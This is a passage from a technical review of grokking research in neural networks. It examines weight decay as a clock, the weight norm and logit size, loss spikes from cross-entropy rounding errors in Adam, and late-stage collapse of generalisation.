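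One way to make training lazier is to multiply the network's output by a large constant, α. A model with one weight, w, shows why. Suppose its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the target output is 1. If α is 100, w has to grow only to 1.005, and the slope of w² changes by 0.5%. If α is 1, w has to reach 1.41, and the slope changes by 41%.

Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its training data using its initial features. It generalises poorly because these features don't suit the task, and it improves later as it slowly learns better ones. Grokking also requires the amount of data to be in the right range. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a network needs on the order of D² examples if its features are fixed, but only about D if it can learn new ones. With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples would be too few for a network with fixed features but potentially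 enough for one that learns them.

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked even though its weight norm rose during training, so grokking doesn't always require the norm to fall. Lowering α also shortened the delay until it vanished, both in the kind of Transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in a network that classified handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had induced grokking on the digits by starting from large weights. Kumar and colleagues removed it without making the initial weights smaller, so the size of the weights can't be the only factor.

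These experiments show that the speed of feature learning can control the delay. They don't rule out the circuit-efficiency explanation for networks that do use weight decay. Slow feature learning could be why general circuits take longer to form, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

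### Seeds, coverage and rounding errors

Many descriptions of grokking rely on a few training runs, but the timing can vary greatly between runs. Manir and Rupa trained five copies of a two-layer network on 20% of the sums modulo 97, changing only the random seed. Four copies grokked, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked by step 400,000. In the run they present as the standard example, held-out accuracy before the jump was 19.9%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the network had already generalised a little, although they describe its accuracy as near chance.

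In other set-ups, the time to grok varies much less between seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to grok was typically 8% of the mean, and it reached 18% for a configuration that was close to not grokking at all.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned Glimmer, a language model with only 11,856 parameters, on small arithmetic tasks and counted how many runs reached at least 70% held-out accuracy at any point. On one task, ab + cd modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded when the training set contained about 8% of the possible inputs. Four of ten succeeded at 20%, and all ten at 30%. A task that looks impossible for a model may therefore just need more training data.

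Weight decay also had to be in the right range. Without it, 20% of runs on addition modulo 10 succeeded, compared with 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues, however, grokked reliably at λ = 1.

Ootani then changed only the number of processor threads, from one to four, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. With the same seeds and data, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, but the total number of successes hardly changed, going from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome of 19 runs out of 100, and the totals were again almost equal. Tiny disturbances can determine whether a particular run generalises without making generalisation more or less likely overall.

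Some of these flips may be small. There are only 100 sums of two digits, and the weight-decay test used 80% of them for training. That left 20 for testing, each worth five percentage points, so a single answer could move a run across the 70% line. Other flips were large, including one from a best score of 80% to 0%.

The Glimmer runs are also unusual examples of grokking. Training accuracy was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy during the rise, so there was no long period of complete memorisation. The model's embeddings did not form the circle that Nanda and colleagues had found, which suggests that networks don't all learn modular addition in quite the same way.

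### Delayed generalisation on unfamiliar inputs

In the arithmetic experiments, the test equations come from the same table as the training equations. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found a similar delay on an out-of-distribution test set. They used the question-forming task described earlier, where a linear rule and a hierarchical rule both fit all the training questions. They also used a verb-tense task with the same ambiguity and a task of closing nested brackets.

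In structural grokking, OOD accuracy keeps rising long after in-distribution accuracy has reached its ceiling. On question formation, OOD accuracy averaged less than 40% across ten seeds at the point where researchers would normally stop training, but approached 90% by the end of 300,000 steps. Earlier studies had concluded that Transformers can't learn the hierarchical rule, partly because they stopped training too soon.

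The weight norm poorly predicted which networks would learn the hierarchical rule. It grew during training at every depth, and the shallowest networks, which never learned the rule, had the largest norms relative to their number of layers. Networks of medium depth did best, and a score for how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree was better than the weight norm at identifying this depth.

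Murty and colleagues describe the rise as gradual, but an average over ten seeds will look gradual even if each network jumps at a different time. The average can also hide reversals. When Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same task, OOD accuracy in many of them swung up and down. Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if it eventually passed 80%, so a run that later fell back could still count.

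Qin and colleagues distinguish ordinary grokking, in which a network moves from memorised answers to a rule, from structural grokking, in which it switches from a rule that already works on all the training questions to a different rule. They attribute the delay to competition between training examples that favour different rules. When the training set contained only examples favouring one rule, their networks learned that rule directly.

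A network can also go through both kinds of delay in turn. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) took Transformers that apply the same layers several times and trained them on questions that require combining facts. The networks first memorised the training questions, then grokked held-out questions from the same distribution. Their OOD accuracy began to rise only when in-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect. Ordinary Transformers went through the first two stages, but their OOD accuracy stayed at zero however long they trained.

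## Weight decay and other slow variables as explanations of the delay

After a network has memorised its training data, weight decay keeps shrinking its weights. One early explanation of the grokking delay treats the size of the weights as a slow variable, one that is still changing long after the training loss has settled. On this account, test accuracy rises once the weights are small enough.

### Flat training loss, uneven test loss

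Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023), in *Omnigrok*, measured how a network's losses depend on its weight norm by training at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step. Below a certain norm, the network couldn't fit the training data, and above it the training loss stayed close to zero, so the curve was L-shaped. The test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and higher on either side, so its curve was U-shaped.

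A network that starts with a large weight norm can fit the training data in many ways that don't generalise. Training quickly finds one of these, and the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes. Weight decay then slowly lowers the norm until the network reaches the region where the test loss is low.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small "student" network that learned to copy a "teacher" from 100 examples. A student that started at twice the usual norm did not generalise without weight decay. With decay, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay strength, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on it. A student that started at half the usual norm generalised quickly with or without decay.

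Enlarged starting weights and small training sets also produced delays on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the jumps were usually less dramatic than in arithmetic. The molecule network grokked with no weight decay at all. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of implicit regularisation, in which training itself favours better solutions, but that does not explain what moved the weights.

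The digits result may not be grokking in the usual sense. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied each network's last layer separately from the earlier layers. In the digits network, the unusual set-up initially made the earlier layers' representations worse, and the late gain in accuracy came partly from repairing this damage. On modular addition and two other standard grokking tasks, the representations improved gradually from the start, but test accuracy didn't show this because the last layer was fitted so closely to the training examples.

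### The decay clock

If the gradient is zero, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The norm after t steps is then

‖θₜ‖ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ‖θ₀‖,

so the time it takes to fall to a fraction r of its starting value is

t = ln(1/r) / −ln(1 − ηλ) ≈ ln(1/r)/(ηλ).

With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, common values in grokking experiments, weight decay alone takes ln(1/0.42)/0.001, or about 870, steps to shrink a weight to 0.42 of its starting value. Halving either η or λ doubles the number of steps.

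Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this reasoning into bounds on the delay. Let V be the squared norm, V_mem its value when the network has memorised the data, and V_post its value after grokking. Ignoring noise from the random batches, the bounds are

(1/(2cηλ)) ln(V_mem/V_post) ≤ delay ≤ (1/(ηλ)) ln(V_mem/V_post),

where c is a constant that depends on the optimiser. The upper bound holds because V shrinks at least at a certain rate, and the lower bound because it can't shrink much faster. The proof assumes that the gradient is exactly zero wherever the network fits the training data. It also assumes that the learning rate is at most λ/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss. At λ = 1 this limits the curvature to 1/η, half the sharpness at which plain gradient descent often settles.

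In ten runs on addition modulo 97, V fell from about 3,900 to about 300. Weight decay alone would take roughly 1,280 steps to produce this drop, and the networks grokked after 1,000 steps on average, before the norm had reached its final value. At a fixed norm ratio, reducing the decay from 1 to 0.1 should have increased the time to grok tenfold, but it increased sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps. The prediction for the learning rate, η, fitted less well. The time to grok multiplied by η should have stayed roughly constant, but it rose from 1.7 to 10 as η fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

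The paper also miscalculates how fast weight decay alone should shrink V, the squared norm of the weights. It uses a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, and concludes from a measured rate of 0.0014 that AdamW shrinks the weights 40% faster than decay alone. But that factor applies to the weights themselves. Their squared norm shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)², which is a rate of 0.002, so the measured shrinkage was 30% slower than decay alone would produce.

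The same group corrected the factor of two in a follow-up. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaced V_post with a threshold V* at which held-out accuracy rises, and added a measured correction κ for AdamW:

delay ≈ (1/(2κηλ)) ln(V_mem/V*).

For a one-layer Transformer, κ was about 0.24, so the 870 steps in the earlier example become about 3,600. The group fitted κ and V* to one combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, even though the delays differed by a factor of up to 41. This is the best evidence that the formula is useful, but the formula still requires a calibration run, and κ differs about twofold between architectures.

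### Why shrinking the weights can change the answers

If weight decay only shrank all the weights by the same factor, it would hardly change a network's accuracy, because in many networks this scales all the logits down and the largest logit stays the largest. The follow-up paper therefore adds a second condition, that the weights must turn far enough away from their direction at memorisation. The required angle was about 47 degrees in its main experiment.

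*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows how weight decay can change the direction of the weight vector, using a model with three weights that is trained to add three numbers. In its only training example, every input is 1 and the answer is 3, so any weights that sum to 3 fit. If training first reaches the weights (4, 1, −2), the model outputs 11 instead of 8 on the new inputs 2, 5 and 1.

As in the two-weight model from the first section, the gradient holds the sum of the weights almost constant while decay shrinks the differences between them. The model therefore drifts towards (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. Its squared norm after t steps is approximately

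3 + 18(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ.

The norm has a floor because the model needs some weight to fit its example. At ηλ = 0.001, the norm takes about 1,620 steps to fall to 0.42 of its starting value, instead of the 870 given by the simple formula. Such a floor is one reason measured norms shrink more slowly than the formula predicts.

The motion that matters is along directions in weight space that change predictions on new examples but not on the training examples. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes these from directions that change no prediction on any input. The difference w₁ − w₂ in the two-weight model is an example of the first kind. For a model that is linear in its weights, Kim proves that only weight decay moves the network along these directions, and that the time this takes is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum. This holds when decay enters the gradient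 as a penalty. If decay acts on the weights directly, as in AdamW, the factor (1 − β) disappears, so at β = 0.9 the movement takes about ten times as long.

Kim also trained a network on modular addition, and the delay grew in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. But Kim's theory covers training on the full dataset with a squared-error loss, not adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Kim says the theory also doesn't explain grokking without explicit weight decay, how networks learn new features, or why the jump is abrupt. The argument about margins and thresholds could explain the abruptness.

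### Slow manifolds and Fenichel's theorem

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model whose slow variable is the strength of a useful feature rather than the weight norm. Each input contains one "core" number, which equals the label (1 or −1) multiplied by a small signal strength ε, and d "nuisance" numbers, which are random and unrelated to the label. With few enough training examples, the model can fit most of the labels from chance patterns in the nuisance numbers.

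Let s be the core feature's contribution to the output, which should end up at 1, and let w be the list of nuisance weights. Without weight decay, and with infinitely small training steps, they obey

dw/dt = (1 − s)a − Bw,

ds/dt = 2εs(1 − s − a·w).

Here a holds the chance correlations between the nuisance numbers and the training labels, and B holds the nuisance numbers' correlations with one another. Because ε is small, s changes slowly. The nuisance weights meanwhile settle where the first equation is zero, at w = (1 − s)b, with b = B⁻¹a. Substituting this into the second equation gives

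ds/dt = 2εq·s(1 − s),

where q is the share of the variation in the labels that the nuisance numbers can't fit.

The points where w = (1 − s)b form a line in weight space, called the slow manifold. The weights reach this line quickly and then move slowly along it. Fenichel's theorem (1979) gives conditions under which this picture is reliable. If every small displacement of the fast variables dies away at some minimum rate with the slow variable held fixed, then for small enough ε there is a true slow manifold close to the approximate one, and nearby paths are drawn to it and follow it.

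The delay follows from these equations. Take 400 training examples, 360 nuisance numbers (so q is about 0.1), ε = 0.001 and a starting value of 0.01 for s. The nuisance weights bring training accuracy above 99% within about 1,000 units of time, where a unit is 1/η training steps. Test accuracy depends on s divided by the norm of w, and changes as follows.

| Time | Core contribution s | Test accuracy |
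|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 23,000 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 31,000 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 37,700 | 0.95 | almost 100% |

This example has no weight decay. Adding it makes the result worse by lowering the final value of s from 1 to 1 − λ/(εq). In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments with ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to stop the model from ever learning the core feature.

The theorem's condition can also fail. As the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples, some nuisance weights settle more and more slowly, with no minimum rate. The model can then learn the core feature long before its test accuracy rises, because the remaining nuisance weights still cause errors. Since the experimenters put the core feature into the data ready-made, the model also doesn't show how long a real network needs to discover one.

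### How the norm behaves across many settings

If weight decay sets the timing, the weight norm should fall before networks generalise, and it usually does when decay is present. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) found that the norm normally starts to fall before test accuracy rises, and argued that this fall is enough to explain the rise.

Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* is the broadest survey, covering 384 combinations of settings on modular addition and division. Kataria tracked the weight norm closely in 20 of these runs, 14 of which had a clear delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would grok (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norms fell faster grokked sooner.

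That pattern is consistent with a clock but is weak evidence for one, because the runs had different learning rates and decay strengths, and either could separately speed up the fall of the norm and the learning of the rule. Across the 297 runs that grokked, the time to grok was proportional to η^(−0.50) and λ^(−0.64), whereas the clock predicts an exponent of −1 for both if the norm has to fall by a fixed ratio. The time depended most strongly on the share of the data used for training, which enters the clock formula only through the two norms. Its exponent was −2.04, so doubling the share cut the time to about a quarter.

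### Holding the norm in place

Experiments that set the norm directly avoid this problem. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 without fixing the norm, and recorded the norm at which they grokked. They then retrained the networks from the same starting weights and, from some point on, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

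| Held norm, relative to the norm at which free runs grokked | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at all of these norms, so none of them was a threshold that a network had to cross. The time to grok varied by a factor of about 19 over the range. Up to a relative norm of 1.25, it grew exponentially, roughly doubling for each 10% added to the norm. Changing the learning rate eightfold altered the time much less, usually by a factor of two or three.

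Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. The speed-up at low norms was no greater than stronger weight decay would have produced. The slowdown at high norms is more informative, because no weight decay setting kept a network's norm that high.

This result also affects how to interpret an experiment in the follow-up on the delay law. When the group froze the norm at memorisation or switched off weight decay, none of six networks grokked, while all three untouched networks did. The group presents this as proof that the norm has to fall. But the frozen networks may have needed more time, because at a relative norm of 1.30 no network in the holding experiment grokked within 20,000 steps, and most did by 30,000.

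The weight norm affects the delay mainly by changing the size of the logits. Larger weights give larger logits, which can push the probabilities of the correct training answers very close to 1, where the cross-entropy loss (−log p) leaves little gradient to learn from. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the effect of logit size from that of the norm by dividing the logits by a fixed number before computing the loss, which changes their size without changing the weights. Holding the norm 15% higher raised the median time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Restoring the logits to their original size at the higher norm undid 83% of that increase, and 89% with a second modulus. The time to memorise hardly changed.

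Truong also tested whether constant rescaling, rather than the norm itself, slows training. Two copies of a network started from the same saved state and underwent the same rescaling at norms 15% apart. The copy with the larger norm took 3.3 to 3.4 times as long to grok. With a squared-error loss, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, a larger norm still lengthened the time to grok by 66% to 89%, for reasons the experiments don't identify.

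Normalisation layers weaken the link between the weight norm and the logits. LayerNorm, which many Transformers use, rescales a network's activations to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer Transformer with LayerNorm, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the time to grok by at most about a factor of two. Removing LayerNorm restored the exponential law, which was about twice as steep as in the simpler network.

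### Grokking with a rising norm

Some networks grok while their weights grow. Kumar and colleagues saw this in the network they trained without weight decay, described in the previous section, and in a polynomial regression task. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it for modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay, where the weight norm rose throughout training.

A theorem in the first delay-law paper states that a delay is possible only if the norm is larger at memorisation than after grokking. The theorem applies only to training with weight decay, so networks trained without it don't contradict the theorem. However, the proof assumes that the norm separates networks that generalise from those that don't, which is the point in dispute. Some of the group's own runs also fit the theorem poorly. At λ = 2, the average squared norm was 599 at memorisation and 602 at the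 end, yet three of ten networks grokked after more than 40,000 steps.

A low norm isn't enough either. With a modulus of 31, networks held 15% below their usual grokking norm memorised the training data but did not generalise in the time allowed.

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether the norm could explain the effect of a different intervention. Howe trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 97 and added a second loss that pulled the network's internal representations of certain examples together. The groups of examples varied between conditions:

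- When the examples in a group had the same sum, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. The fastest took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same seed without the extra loss.
- When they had the same difference, a − b, 14 of 15 runs generalised, but typically no faster than ordinary training.
- When the groups were random, none of 20 runs generalised.

The extra loss also doubled or tripled the weight norm. Howe therefore recorded the norm at every epoch of the same-sum runs and imposed the same sequence of norms on ordinary training with the same starting weights. None of these 15 runs generalised, including the one that copied the norms of a run that had grokked in 9,800 epochs, so the changes in norm clearly weren't what had helped the same-sum runs.

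These failures are expected given the holding experiment. At two or three times the usual norm, ordinary training should be extremely slow, and the copied runs ended up with huge logits and almost no uncertainty about their training answers. The control therefore shows that a network can generalise at a norm where ordinary training stalls, if something else pushes it to form suitable features, but it doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant. Same-difference groups probably worked because subtraction needs the same wave-like features as addition.

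Howe's other results support a role for both. Holding the norm low, with no extra loss, made networks grok a median of 8.6 times faster. A companion study, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), pulled together the representations of a + b and b + a, which are equal, without using labels. This made grokking 2.7 times faster on its own and 17 times faster when combined with a low norm, though only five runs tested the combination.

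### Entropy and rank as rival variables

Another proposal puts the slow variable in the network's activations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly the activations just before the output layer spread over the available directions. If pₖ is the share of their variance along direction k, out of d directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

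H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ)/ln d.

H is 1 when the variance is spread evenly across all directions and 0 when it all lies along one. In ten runs on modular arithmetic, H fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised. With 128 directions, that value is equivalent to variance spread evenly over about 19 of them.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, the group mixed the network's representations during training to keep the entropy high. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of an ordinary run, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks still grokked. A change in the norm therefore can't account for the delay.

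It is less clear that entropy can explain the delay. Mixing representations may damage the network's calculation in ways other than changing the entropy, which could slow learning. Entropy also fell in simpler networks, without attention, that never grokked in these experiments. The group concludes that the fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, but a delay doesn't establish that it is necessary.

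A related measure, the effective rank of a weight matrix, falls too late to cause the jump. It is roughly the number of directions the matrix makes substantial use of, and several earlier studies found that it falls around the time of grokking. But Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, kept training long after the jump and found that the rank of the embedding matrix went on falling for at least 10,000 steps. In one set of runs it was about 48 when the network grokked and about 12 at the end, so a network can evidently generalise long before its embedding has become simple.

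The size of this lag depends on the architecture. In a Transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time the network grokked. Adding LayerNorm alone reduced this to 25%. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) manipulated rank directly, for example by capping it or reducing weight matrices to a few directions, and also concluded that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause. Both results are compatible with the early fall in spectral entropy, which was measured on activations rather than weights. "Compression" therefore refers to several events, which can happen thousands of steps apart.

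### What the norm controls

The weight norm is not a necessary cause of grokking in general, since networks can grok without weight decay, while their norm rises, or at a norm that an experimenter holds fixed. But in small networks without normalisation layers, the norm strongly affects how long generalisation takes. With a cross-entropy loss, it does so mostly by setting the size of the logits. Which features the network learns depends on other things, such as the amount of data and any extra training signal. Most of these measurements come from one small group in Hanoi and from modular arithmetic, though Howe independently found that lower norms speed up grokking.

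Weight decay would act fast enough to matter in a large language model. With a typical weight decay of 0.1 and the learning rate that OLMo3-32B had at 2.17 trillion tokens, decay alone would shrink a weight by about 10% over the 2,384 steps to the next checkpoint. In the toy case of a rule competing with a cue, a 7% change in the rule's strength was enough to make accuracy collapse. However, large language models generally have normalisation layers, which weaken the effect of the weight norm on the output. Steady decay also could explain a collapse but not the recovery that followed.

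## Generalisation that is gained and then lost

A network can reach the general solution and then leave it. Varma and colleagues caused this by training grokked networks further on too few examples, but it also happens when the training data stay the same. In that case, either something in the optimiser pushes the weights away or another solution fits the data better.

### Slingshots

A slingshot is a spike in training loss, accompanied by a sudden rise in the weight norm, after the network has fitted its training data. Thilak and colleagues described slingshots in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic with Adam. Long stretches of near-zero loss alternated with spikes, and test accuracy jumped when the loss spiked.

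The mechanism is easiest to follow in a task called sparse parity, with AdamW as the optimiser. The input is a string of, say, 40 bits, and the network has to report whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. It has to work out from the examples which three matter. Let the right answer y be 1 or −1, let ŷ be the output, and let the loss be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ). This loss is exactly zero once the output is on the right side by at least 1. A slingshot can then develop as follows:

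1. The network fits every training example, so the loss and the gradient are exactly zero.
2. Adam's momentum halves about every seven steps and soon vanishes. The second moment, v, halves only about every 690 steps. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights, with no gradient to oppose it.
3. The outputs shrink with the weights until one of them falls below 1. The gradient, g, suddenly returns.
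4. If v has decayed to almost nothing, the momentum is now 0.1g and v is 0.001g². Each affected weight moves by η × 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2η, whereas a steady gradient would move it by η.
5. If the next gradients point the same way, momentum builds up faster than √v. The step grows to 4.2η on the second update and peaks at about 6.6η on the twelfth. Since the outputs had become too small, these steps push the weights outwards and the norm jumps.

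Resetting Adam's averages just before the gradient returns would cut the first step to η, because the correction for starting at zero would then scale up both averages.

This explanation requires weight decay that acts separately from the gradient, because without it the weights would stop moving in line 2. But Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots without any weight decay and with a cross-entropy loss, whose gradient should never be exactly zero, so those slingshots must have had another trigger.

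### A rounding error in the loss

The trigger turned out to be a rounding error. For cross-entropy, let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the wrong logits. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient with respect to the right logit is

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but standard software computes the left one. In 32-bit numbers, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 gives exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, so the gradient on the correct logit becomes zero, while the gradients on the wrong logits stay positive. For example, with a correct logit of 9 and two wrong logits of −9, the gradients should be about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but the computer returns zero for the first. Prieto and colleagues identified this error in 2025 and found that it can stall grokking.

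Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, worked out how it leads to slingshots. The gradients on all the logits should sum to zero, which keeps the average of the output layer's weight vectors fixed. Without the right answer's gradient, each update pushes this average in the opposite direction to the average feature vector (the activations that feed the output layer). The shifted weights then make the average feature vector grow, which pushes the weights further. Both grow by a factor of about 1 + ηq/√K per step, where K is the number of possible answers and q is the probability left on the wrong ones.

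Examples near the decision boundary have the largest q, so their features move fastest. Eventually some of them fall back below the cutoff and their missing gradients return. By then Adam's second moment is tiny, so the resulting update is typically about 50 times as large as the one an epoch earlier, and it returns the loss to the level of random guessing.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent and an idealised arrangement of the features, whereas the spikes occur under Adam. The experimental evidence is more direct, because the spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the weights in 32 bits and computed only the loss in 64 bits. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier view that the shape of the loss surface causes slingshots.

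Using 64 bits only moves the cutoff to a margin of about 37. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) removed the cutoff in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* by computing the right-hand side of the formula directly, and the spikes disappeared in their experiments too.

The last stage, an unusually large step after v has shrunk, can happen without a rounding error. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes loss spikes to v, the second moment, continuing to fall while the gradients are already rising, in models ranging from small networks to large Transformers. The curvature, rescaled by v, then stays above the stability threshold of 2/η for some time. Hinge-loss and cross-entropy slingshots therefore have different triggers but probably share this last stage.

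### Why some spikes help

In the modular-division runs of Liu and colleagues, test accuracy jumped at each slingshot. Barron and colleagues attribute such gains to the spike increasing the weight norm, which acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. If a network has LayerNorm before its output layer and no weight decay, doubling the preceding weights leaves the logits unchanged, but a step of the same length turns the weights by only half the angle.

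In other set-ups, the spikes hurt generalisation. On addition modulo 31 with strong weight decay, networks with the standard loss ended at 94% test accuracy on average, while those with the corrected loss reached 100% and grokked faster on all five seeds. On a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay or LayerNorm, the two versions improved together until test accuracy reached 61%. A single spike around step 1,250 then cut the standard network's accuracy to 23%, while the corrected network went on to reach 85%.

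In the second result, the network clearly gained generalisation and then lost it because of a rounding error, rather than because there was a better solution elsewhere in weight space. This also limits what we can conclude from the gains on modular division. A spike that coincides with an improvement may have helped only because the learning rate was too high.

With weight decay, Adam's small constant ε determines whether a network reaches the cutoff at all. The weights stop moving when

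g/(|g| + ε) + λθ = 0.

Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, this gives |g| ≈ ελ|θ|. Gradients shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, so the margin levels off near ln(1/ε). At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this limit is 18.4, just above the cutoff of 16.6, and the network slingshots. At 10⁻⁷, the limit is 16.1, below the cutoff, and Barron and colleagues report that even the standard loss settles without spikes. Many grokking experiments use the default ε, so some of the irregular accuracy curves in the literature may contain slingshots.

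### Collapse long after grokking

Test accuracy can also decline long after grokking while training accuracy hardly changes. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this "anti-grokking" in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data. They started the weights at eight times their usual size to encourage grokking. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%.

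A one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113 averaged 97% test accuracy in its best phase and 68% later. Both networks still generalised considerably after their declines, since guessing would score 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes both declines as a collapse "back to chance".

The rounding error behind slingshots can't have caused the decline on digits, because that network used a squared-error loss and 64-bit numbers. Adam may still be involved, because its steps stay near full length even when the gradients are tiny, until the gradients become comparable to ε. The gradients also vary slightly between batches, so the weights can keep wandering for millions of steps after the network has fitted the data. A run with plain gradient descent would show whether this contributes to the decline.

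Weight decay made the decline on digits much milder. At the strength used (λ = 0.01, with η = 0.0005), decay alone halves a weight every 139,000 steps, which is fast enough to hold back slow growth over 10 million steps. A follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports a similar decline in a GPT-2-style model that had learned to combine facts. That model also had weight decay, but it was so weak that it would take almost 7 million steps to halve a weight, and the run lasted only 1.5 million.

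The modular-addition network, like the one Nanda and colleagues analysed, adds numbers using waves at a few frequencies. Those frequencies held 89% of the energy in the embedding matrix at peak accuracy and 12% after the decline. But they were still the strongest frequencies, and the right answer still received the highest logit on average. These measurements suggest that the general circuit survived, but other contributions to the logits grew large enough to outweigh it on many sums. Prakash and Martin call the decline "catastrophic forgetting", which fits their measurements less well.

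### A test for extreme weights

Prakash and Martin propose a way to detect this kind of overfitting from the weights alone. They randomly shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. If the entries are independent and none is exceptionally large, random matrix theory predicts that almost all the eigenvalues lie below

λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²,

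where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. They count any eigenvalue clearly above this edge as a "correlation trap".

The name is somewhat misleading, because shuffling destroys any correlation between the positions of the entries and preserves only their sizes. A single entry of size a guarantees an eigenvalue of at least a²/N, so in the first layer of the digits network (784 by 200), one weight more than 42 standard deviations from zero is enough. That layer developed a weight of −14.78, about 90 times the standard deviation of its starting weights.

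On the digits, the first paper reports no traps before the decline and an average of 7.5 in the first layer after it. However, an earlier version of the work, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), reports one trap in each of the two main layers at peak accuracy. In the follow-up, one table gives none at peak accuracy and another gives an average of 2.3 across three layers, compared with 34 during the decline. The rise is large either way, but a network can evidently have a few traps and still generalise well.

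The follow-up also tests what produces the traps. The first paper attributed them to a shift in the average weight, but subtracting each layer's average left 36.4 of 38.2 traps. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each trap in that layer, left 22.8, so a few dozen of the nearly 200,000 weights accounted for about 40% of the traps.

To see whether traps cause the decline, Prakash and Martin continued training from the final digits checkpoint for 3,000 epochs under three conditions.

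| Condition | Test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8% |
| Editing the largest weights | 58.9% |
| Removing the traps | 64.5% |

All three started at 50.3%. Removing the traps clearly helped, but the simpler edit achieved more than half of the gain. A similar network that started from smaller weights averaged 89% in its best phase. If that is a fair guide, neither edit fully restored the network. The experiment ran for only 15,000 steps (3,000 epochs of five batches each), too few to show that the decline is permanent, because the decline took place over millions of steps.

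Not every trap is harmful, since removing some lowered test accuracy and removing others had no effect. The team therefore ranks traps by how much removing them changes the output on random inputs. This measure correlated well with the change in test error (0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks). The team also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but has not shown that those traps affect generalisation.

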